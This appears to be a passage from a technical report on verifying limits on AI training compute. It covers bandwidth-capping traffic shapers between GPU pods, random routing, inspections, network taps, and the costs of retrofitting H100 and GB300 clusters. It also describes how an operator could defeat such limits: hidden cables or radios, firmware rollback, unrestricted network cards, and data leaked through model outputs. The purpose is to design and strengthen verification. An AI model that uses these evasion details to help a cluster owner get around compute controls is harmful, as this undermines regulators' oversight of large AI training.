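If the operator can choose which pods share a router, it could put pods with the same stage behind the same router, so that every delivery reached a pod that could use it. This would raise f to 1 and cut the estimated slowdown from about 1,500 to 94, or from about 370 to 24 with compression. The 10,000 pods could then finish Lucid's example run in about three months instead of four years.

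Lucid recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, the owner would have to send every pod the data for a new stage, which would take roughly 30 to 70 hours under the cap. If reshuffles were weekly, an owner who lost 67 hours to moving data could still train for the other 101, and the slowdown would rise only from a factor of 24 to about 40, although Lucid suggests that even weekly reshuffles would be a serious burden. Daily reshuffles would be much safer, because the owner could never finish moving the data before the next reshuffle.

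#### Smaller models

Smaller models are also slowed less. A model with 12 trillion parameters, twice the permitted size, needs only four pods. If it passes as many numbers between stages as the larger model and uses the same share of its parameters per token, the formula gives a slowdown by a factor of about 300, or about 75 with compression.

A model with up to 3.8 trillion parameters fits in one pod even during training, so its traffic crosses no boundaries and the formula gives no penalty. The owner could also train copies in many pods and average their changes occasionally, as in DiLoCo. Random routing would hardly interfere, because every pod needs the same averaged changes.

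At one byte per parameter, sending the changes to the largest such model would take about 8.5 hours. A pod that trained for 500 steps of four million tokens between exchanges would compute for about three hours. If it could compute while sending, the run would take roughly three times as long as without the cap. Lucid's claim that the cap and router would still keep such runs from using many pods efficiently therefore looks too optimistic. It is uncertain whether the method works at this scale, since Lucid puts the largest public runs of this kind at about 10 billion parameters.

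Lucid says the design targets only models larger than the pods were sized for. It leaves smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod to a later system that would record traffic and repeat some of the computation.

### Two boxes in series

The main advantage of a separate box is that it doesn't require chip makers' help. Off-the-shelf equipment can slow a link to 1 Gbit/s, and an operator can add it to racks already in service. The shaper only counts bytes, so the inspector doesn't need access to the model's weights or users' unencrypted data.

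It also lets two rival governments enforce the cap without trusting each other's hardware. Each could build a shaper, and the operator could connect both in series on the same uplink. All traffic has to pass through both, so the cap holds as long as either one works properly, and neither government has to examine the other's chips. But a fault in either box, or a deliberate shutdown by either side, takes the pod offline.

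A random router is harder to duplicate, because only the last router in the line chooses the pod. Lucid suggests that the two sides design the router together from common parts or open standards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a method that might help. Each side's device commits to a number before it learns the other's. The devices then reveal both numbers and combine them, so neither side can control the result. The paper uses the combined numbers to fill in parts of network packets, but a router could use them to choose pods, and both sides could check its choices.

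### Inspections and racks that only serve

The owner could bypass the shaper with a direct cable between racks, just as they could bypass a limit in the switches. Inspectors therefore have to open the GPU servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. They also have to check the storage, because hidden drives would let each pod hold more stages, which would raise f.

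After the first inspection, Lucid would rely on cameras, custom enclosures around the servers, random spot checks and measures against wireless networking. Lucid leaves a full security analysis of these measures for later, which is a large gap.

Inspectors can probably worry less about accidental signals, such as radio waves from a server's memory. nacicankaya reports that one of the fastest known methods of this kind sends about 1,000 bits per second over three metres, a millionth of Lucid's cap. An owner would need a hidden radio or cable to train across racks.

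Lucid considers the restrictions on what a pod may do the heaviest burden for model developers. Pods could only receive requests and return answers. Engineers could no longer debug software interactively on the rack, install packages as needed, fine-tune a model there or connect it directly to a database. To search the web or run code, a model would have to describe the action in its answer. A program outside the pod would carry it out and send the result back as a new request.

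Random routing makes long conversations and agent tasks take more computation. Normally, a server keeps its intermediate results from earlier in a conversation and processes only the new text. Under Lucid's design, the next request usually goes to a different pod, which has to read everything again. If an AI agent had built up 100,000 tokens of context and then made 50 tool calls, the pods would have to read about five million tokens, which is about 11 seconds of one pod's full reading capacity. If the intermediate results could be reused, a pod would have to read little more than the original 100,000.

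Lucid's cap allows for this extra reading, but the operator would still need more GPUs to serve the same users. The company says the effect on performance needs more research. One of its ideas is to let a busy pod send the router a request for a break of about ten seconds. An auditor would have to limit these breaks, because an owner could use them to remove the wrong pods and steer data to the right one.

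### What a device at each network level misses

A shaper measures only how much data passes, while taps can also record what the data contains, but only on the links they cover. The research note on taps by Naci Cankaya (online name nacicankaya) compares several positions. The costs below are shares of the data centre's total cost and exclude physical security.

| Position of the tap | What it can record | What it misses | Estimated cost |
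|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | requests, answers and administrators' commands | all traffic that stays inside the building | under 0.01% |
| Storage network | models and training data being loaded, and saved copies of a model | gradients sent directly between GPUs | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between pods | gradients exchanged by copies of a model in different pods | all traffic that stays within a pod | about 0.2% |
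| Optical links inside a pod | data exchanged between its servers or racks | NVLink traffic within a server or rack | up to about 1.5% |

Whether a gap matters depends on how much computing power is behind it. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so an owner could complete a frontier training run without sending anything past a tap between pods.

NVIDIA's racks are also getting larger. According to the note, the planned Rubin Ultra NVL576 would have about 150 TB of GPU memory, and one such rack could probably train a model of today's frontier size. At Lucid's figure of eight bytes per parameter, that is enough memory to train a model with nearly 19 trillion parameters. A shaper at the edge of the rack would not slow a training run that fits inside it.

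Lucid's rules would forbid treating such a large rack as one pod, because a pod may be no bigger than the permitted model needs. The operator would have to divide the rack, probably with NVSwitch partitions. A regulator would then need NVIDIA's help to keep the operator from changing the partitions, and the design would lose one of its main advantages.

Taps inside the data centre also have to handle far more data. In one example with 256 GPUs, the links to other pods can carry about 205 terabits per second. Storing all of that is impractical, so the note suggests putting a splitter on every optical link to divert a little of the light. A separate optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The recorder might capture only 0.01% of the traffic, but the owner couldn't know which part.

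Diverting a tenth of the light to the tap weakens the signal by about half a decibel. According to the note, this would cause measurably more link failures across a large cluster. Some short optical links have too little signal to spare for this kind of tap.

### The Oxford and MIRI designs

Two other designs also place equipment outside the server, but they record traffic instead of slowing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper by Cankaya and colleagues, which proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Data leaving the building would pass through it in three steps:

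1. The device overwrites parts of each packet that could hide a message, such as padding and freely chosen connection numbers.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't send a message through their timing.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier.

The operator keeps the original data, and a secure facility checks it if the verifier questions a hash. An optical splitter on the verifier's line gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

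The traffic shaper is meant to stop an owner from getting the results of secret work out of the building. It doesn't limit which chips communicate inside. The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers, because a repeated computation may not reproduce every token exactly and the owner can hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

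They think better ways to repeat a computation exactly could close most of this gap. They had not yet built the device, and their software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, about 4% of Lucid's 1 Gbit/s. Other researchers have used a programmable switch for the overwriting step on 100-gigabit links, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has a draft of a broader design. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests placing taps around pods as small as a few hundred accelerators if the pods only serve models. Where training is permitted, the taps might have to surround the whole cluster, or inspectors would need taps on the links that carry gradients.

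Cankaya argues that rival states are unlikely to trust the same complex chip, because changes made during manufacture can be almost impossible to find. Each side would therefore supply its own processors and compare their results. The only parts both sides would have to inspect are simple ones such as optical splitters, which can be little more than two fused glass fibres. At least three small clusters in a sealed area of the operator's data centre would repeat a sample of the recorded work to check it. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each trust one cluster, and no result would leave unless all three agreed.

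According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, intercepted traffic should help show that an operator runs only approved models and has no unreported training runs, even within a single rack. Lucid's shaper can't provide this evidence, because it allows any computation that stays inside the pod. Cankaya wrote or led the work on both designs and the research note, so they are not independent support for the approach.

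The two kinds of box could share an uplink. Lucid presents the shaper as a first phase that operators could install quickly, followed by a second phase of taps and repeated computation. The second phase would be much harder to agree on, because the operator would have to let a checking system process its model weights and its users' data.

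## Retrofitting an installed cluster of 1,016 GPUs

Lucid Computing designed its traffic shaper for racks already in service, but an operator could also add a limit to existing GPUs, network cards or switches. NVIDIA has published the parts list for its DGX H100 SuperPOD, a standard design for clusters of H100s, so the design is useful for comparing the work involved.

### What the cluster contains

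NVIDIA (2023) builds the cluster from groups of 32 servers with eight GPUs each. Four full groups would have 128 servers, but the appliances that manage the network need one server's connections. That leaves 127 servers and 1,016 GPUs.

Inside each server, four NVSwitch chips connect the eight GPUs over NVLink. Eight ConnectX-7 chips, the predecessors of the ConnectX-8, connect the GPUs to other servers at 50 GB/s each. These network chips sit on two mezzanine cards, and NVIDIA pairs each one with one GPU. The table combines these figures with the switch counts in NVIDIA's *Major Components*.

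| Part | Per server | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, each with its own link controller | 8 | 1,016 |
| NVSwitch chips | 4 | 508 |
| ConnectX-7 chips for traffic between GPUs | 8 | 1,016 |
| Mezzanine cards that hold these chips | 2 | 254 |
| ConnectX-7 cards for storage and management | 2 | 254 |
| InfiniBand switches for traffic between GPUs | – | 48 |
| InfiniBand switches for storage | – | 16 |
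| Ethernet switches for management | – | 16 |

The 48 switches for traffic between GPUs consist of 32 leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and 16 spine switches, which connect the leaf switches to one another. Each group of 32 servers has eight leaf switches, one for GPU 1 in every server in the group, one for GPU 2, and so on. Juniper Networks' *Rail Optimized Fabric* describes the same layout for Ethernet and calls each set of same-numbered GPUs a rail.

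A limit in those 48 switches would not cover the cluster's other networks. The storage network gives each server at least 40 GB/s, so two servers could use it to exchange the 140 GB of gradients from the Fixed Set example in 3.5 seconds. Each server also has two 100-gigabit management links, which together could carry the same data in under six seconds. A switch-based limit therefore has to cover at least 72 of the 80 switches. The other eight have 1-gigabit ports and mainly serve the small computers that manage each device.

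### Firmware for the GPUs and NVSwitches

The operator can't add a limit that needs circuits the H100 lacks, such as those for NVLink encryption, without replacing all 1,016 GPUs. A weaker limit might need only new firmware, which NVIDIA would have to write and sign.

NVIDIA supplies the firmware for the GPUs and NVSwitches together. According to NVIDIA (2024), an operator who updates the GPUs has to update everything else in their tray too. One update could therefore change all 1,016 link controllers and all 508 NVSwitch chips.

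NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* gives a firmware update time of 11 minutes and 11 seconds per tray. NVIDIA's tool updates servers one at a time, so 127 servers would take about 24 hours. An operator who ran many copies of the tool at once could probably finish in under an hour, including restarts. The operator would have to stop jobs on the GPUs but would not need to buy any parts.

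Enforcing the limit in GPU firmware is cheap, but the firmware would have to limit PCIe traffic as well as NVLink, or the 127 servers could still train a model together. The NVSwitches don't handle PCIe traffic, so changing them helps only if the limit is smaller than the eight GPUs in each server.

If the cluster needed new NVSwitch chips, technicians would have to replace 127 circuit boards, because the chips are soldered on. For one of its H100 servers, Lenovo lists special tools for removing this board and fresh thermal material for the GPUs and NVSwitches. Individual GPUs are easier to replace, although Lenovo's *Rear H100/H200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the job to Lenovo-certified technicians.

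### New firmware or new network cards

Updating a server's ConnectX-7 firmware takes about 30 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*. Updating the whole cluster would take about 64 hours one server at a time, or perhaps an hour if all the updates ran together. In its 2024 guide, NVIDIA also tells operators to cut all power to the server afterwards. Each server has six power supplies, so doing this by hand would mean unplugging 762 cords across the cluster. Remotely controlled power strips would avoid this.

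The update would have to include the 254 storage and management cards. Some servers also have an optional Intel card with two 100-gigabit ports. Intel would presumably have to add the limit to that card, or an inspector could require the operator to remove it.

NVIDIA's sample output for the update lists the ConnectX-7 chips on the mezzanine cards with secure boot enabled but "crypto disabled". NVIDIA could probably still add a speed cap in firmware. A secure list of permitted peers also needs encryption, so it would require new cards unless NVIDIA can turn on the encryption circuits in the existing ones.

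Replacing the mezzanine cards would take much more work. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to servicing these machines lists the storage card, but not the mezzanine cards, among the parts customers can replace. Even the storage card's replacement procedure has 18 steps, including shutting down the server and sliding out its motherboard.

NVIDIA does not say how long it takes to replace the mezzanine cards, so any labour figure is a rough estimate. Suppose two technicians need two hours per server to replace all the network cards, update their firmware and run the 20-minute stress test that NVIDIA recommends. The cluster would take 508 person-hours, or about eight working days for four pairs of technicians. Each server would be out of use for only two hours, but a training job that needed every server might have to stop for all eight days.

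The operator would need 254 new mezzanine cards and 254 new storage cards. No company appears to have quoted a price for versions of these cards with a peer limit.

### Fewer switches to change

Partitions and rate limits in the existing switches would cost almost nothing to turn on, but locking them would require new NVIDIA firmware or replacement switches.

If two technicians need two hours to replace a switch and reconnect its cables, replacing 72 switches would take 288 person-hours, a little over half the estimate for the network cards. They could do this without opening the servers. Removing a leaf switch would disconnect one of the eight links that each connected server uses for traffic between GPUs, so some jobs might continue at a lower speed.

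The operator has an even simpler option if the permitted set has 256 GPUs, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example. Each full group of 32 servers has exactly that many, and traffic between different groups' leaf switches must pass through the 16 spine switches. The operator could separate the groups by giving each one four spine switches, the number NVIDIA uses in a cluster with a single group. Each group would still need spine switches so that its differently numbered GPUs could exchange data. One person could move the necessary 768 of the 1,024 cables between leaf and spine switches in about 13 hours, at a minute per cable. The storage and management networks would still connect the groups, so they would need caps.

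For smaller sets, the limit has to be in the leaf switches. A server's eight links go to eight different leaf switches, and one switch without the limit would leave 32 servers with an unrestricted 50 GB/s link each. The GPUs in each server could combine their gradients over NVLink and send 140 GB through that link in 2.8 seconds.

### Between four and 127 new boxes

If the traffic shapers are separate boxes, the number needed depends on the size of the pod. The cluster needs 127 if every server is a pod, or four if every group of 32 servers is a pod. If two governments each insisted on their own boxes, these numbers would double to 254 and eight. None of this requires NVIDIA's signature, since the boxes' makers would sign their own firmware.

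Installing the shapers would take less work than changing the existing network. With one server per pod, the operator would have to disconnect all 1,016 links between the servers and the leaf switches. Each socket carries two links, so an inspector would have to check and seal 508 sockets. If each took five minutes, the work would take about 42 hours. The operator would also have to route storage and management traffic through the shaper and disconnect any spare ports.

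Larger pods avoid most of this because the operator can keep the leaf switches and divide the spine switches among the pods. But each pod would probably need its own storage system, or all its storage traffic would have to fit under the shaper's cap.

### Undoing the limit

In the table below, the times for undoing firmware updates are based on NVIDIA's update times plus a restart. The other times are rough estimates. They assume that the owner already has any replacement parts and is willing to break the rules.

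| Retrofit | Who can undo it | Time needed | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and NVSwitch firmware | the operator, unless NVIDIA blocks old versions | about half an hour per server | signed attestation, requested at random times |
| Network-card firmware | the operator, unless NVIDIA blocks old versions | about 45 minutes per server | signed attestation from every registered card |
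| New network cards | an owner with unrestricted cards | one to two hours per server | attestation, card serial numbers and seals on the server |
| Settings on existing switches | the operator | minutes for the whole cluster | active settings, read by equipment the operator doesn't control |
| Locked switches | an owner with ordinary switches | about two hours per switch | attestation, cabling and camera recordings |
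| Separate shapers | anyone who can plug in a cable | minutes per server | broken seals, cabling and camera recordings |

The first two rows depend on whether old firmware still works. NVIDIA's 2024 guide explains how to return to an earlier version. The operator logs in to the server's management controller, turns on a setting that forces the update, installs the old package and turns the setting off. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still has a chapter on this in 2026. The old package has a valid NVIDIA signature, so to prevent operators from reinstalling it, NVIDIA would have to make the devices permanently reject every version without the limit.

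NVIDIA's update tool can also list the firmware version of every GPU and NVSwitch in a server. This would help an honest operator find servers that had missed an update, but a dishonest operator could alter the list before an inspector saw it. With half an hour's notice, a dishonest operator could also reinstall the limited version and pass a genuine check.

Signed attestation is better evidence, and the ConnectX-7 already supports it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the company vouches for its devices and publishes the fingerprints that genuine firmware should produce. Outsiders can write their own software to check the fingerprints, but they still have to trust NVIDIA's list.

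According to NVIDIA, the card reports fingerprints of its security fuses and of the code it runs, but the published list omits the fuses. The fingerprints would cover a cap built into the firmware but, as with the ConnectX-8, not rules the operator loads later. A future version will also report whether anyone has used a debugging token on the card since its last reset. That would help an inspector find a card whose owner had used debugging firmware to bypass the limit.

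Hardware that a retrofit removes is also a risk. After replacing the mezzanine cards, the operator would have 254 unrestricted cards that fit these servers. A regulator should take them away or watch their destruction, and do the same with any replaced switches.

The owner could reconnect all 127 servers without undoing the whole retrofit, by putting one unrestricted 400-gigabit card in each and linking them with 127 cables and a handful of switches. The storage slot is the easiest place for such a card because NVIDIA already lets customers replace the card there. ConnectX-7 cards also support Ethernet, so the owner could buy the switches from Juniper or another company.

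### One GPU, one server or 256 GPUs

Only a limit in GPU firmware could isolate a single GPU on its own, because the firmware could limit both NVLink and PCIe. An NVSwitch can put one GPU in its own partition, but that GPU could still exchange data through its network card.

In practice, the smallest unit that network cards can limit is a server, and all the server's cards have to enforce the limit. Each ConnectX-7 is paired with one GPU, but if only that card slows traffic, the GPU can send its data over NVLink to a neighbour with an unrestricted card.

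A port on a leaf switch leads to one of these cards, so the smallest unit that can be controlled there is again the server, and doing so takes matching rules in eight switches. At the spine switches, the smallest unit is a group of 256 GPUs. A shaper controls the server or group behind its cable.

The smallest possible unit, a single server, isn't always the most useful, because serving a model too large for one server requires joining several into a pod. The operator could do this fairly easily by changing the rules on the leaf switches, but with a shaper on every server it would have to move cables and boxes.

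### The same count for 72-GPU racks

Fourteen GB300 racks hold 1,008 GPUs, almost as many as the SuperPOD. The next table compares the parts a retrofit would have to change.

| Part | H100 SuperPOD | 14 GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,016 | 1,008 |
| NVSwitch chips | 508, soldered to 127 boards | 252, in 126 removable trays |
| Network chips for traffic between GPUs | 1,016 on 254 cards | 1,008 on 504 cards |
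| Cards for storage and management | 254 ConnectX-7 | 252 BlueField-3 |
| Shapers, with one server or rack per pod | 127 | 14 |

The main difference is at the pod boundary, where the cluster needs only a ninth as many shapers if each pod is one rack. The smallest group that network cards can limit also grows from eight GPUs to 72, unless NVSwitch partitions divide the rack.

Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* requires certified technicians to replace the removable NVSwitch trays, but an owner could train its own.

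Firmware updates involve more separate steps. For each GB200 NVLink switch tray, NVIDIA estimates 12 minutes for the management controller, four for the start-up firmware and two for a programmable chip, or 18 minutes for these parts alone. It also tells operators to power-cycle the trays after updating each component. Lenovo has technicians update each of the four ConnectX-8 ports in a GB300 compute tray individually. Fourteen racks would need 1,008 of these port updates, so operators would almost certainly automate them.

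### Waiting for new chips

If the limit needs new chips, the SuperPOD's 1,016 GPUs will stay unrestricted until their owner retires them. NVIDIA released the first firmware for the DGX H100 in 2023, and its current instructions use a package dated November 2026, so it still supports these servers after more than three years. The servers may stay in use even longer, because owners can keep running them after support ends.

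*Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that new chips would take five and a half to eight years in total to become widespread. If development started in December 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that this delay is about as long as chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough for such rules to work.

The share of computing power under the limit could rise quickly once the new chips went on sale, even if nobody retired an old one. If total AI computing power doubled every two years and every new chip had the limit, restricted chips would provide half of the total after two years and three quarters after four. If the total doubled every year, they would provide about 94% after four years.

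These percentages are less reassuring for a regulator worried about one determined owner. The old chips' share of the total would fall but their number wouldn't, and owners who upgraded might sell theirs. An H100 bought in late 2026 and kept for six years would still be in use at the end of 2032. Until then, a regulator would have to rely on firmware, switches or separate boxes to limit it.
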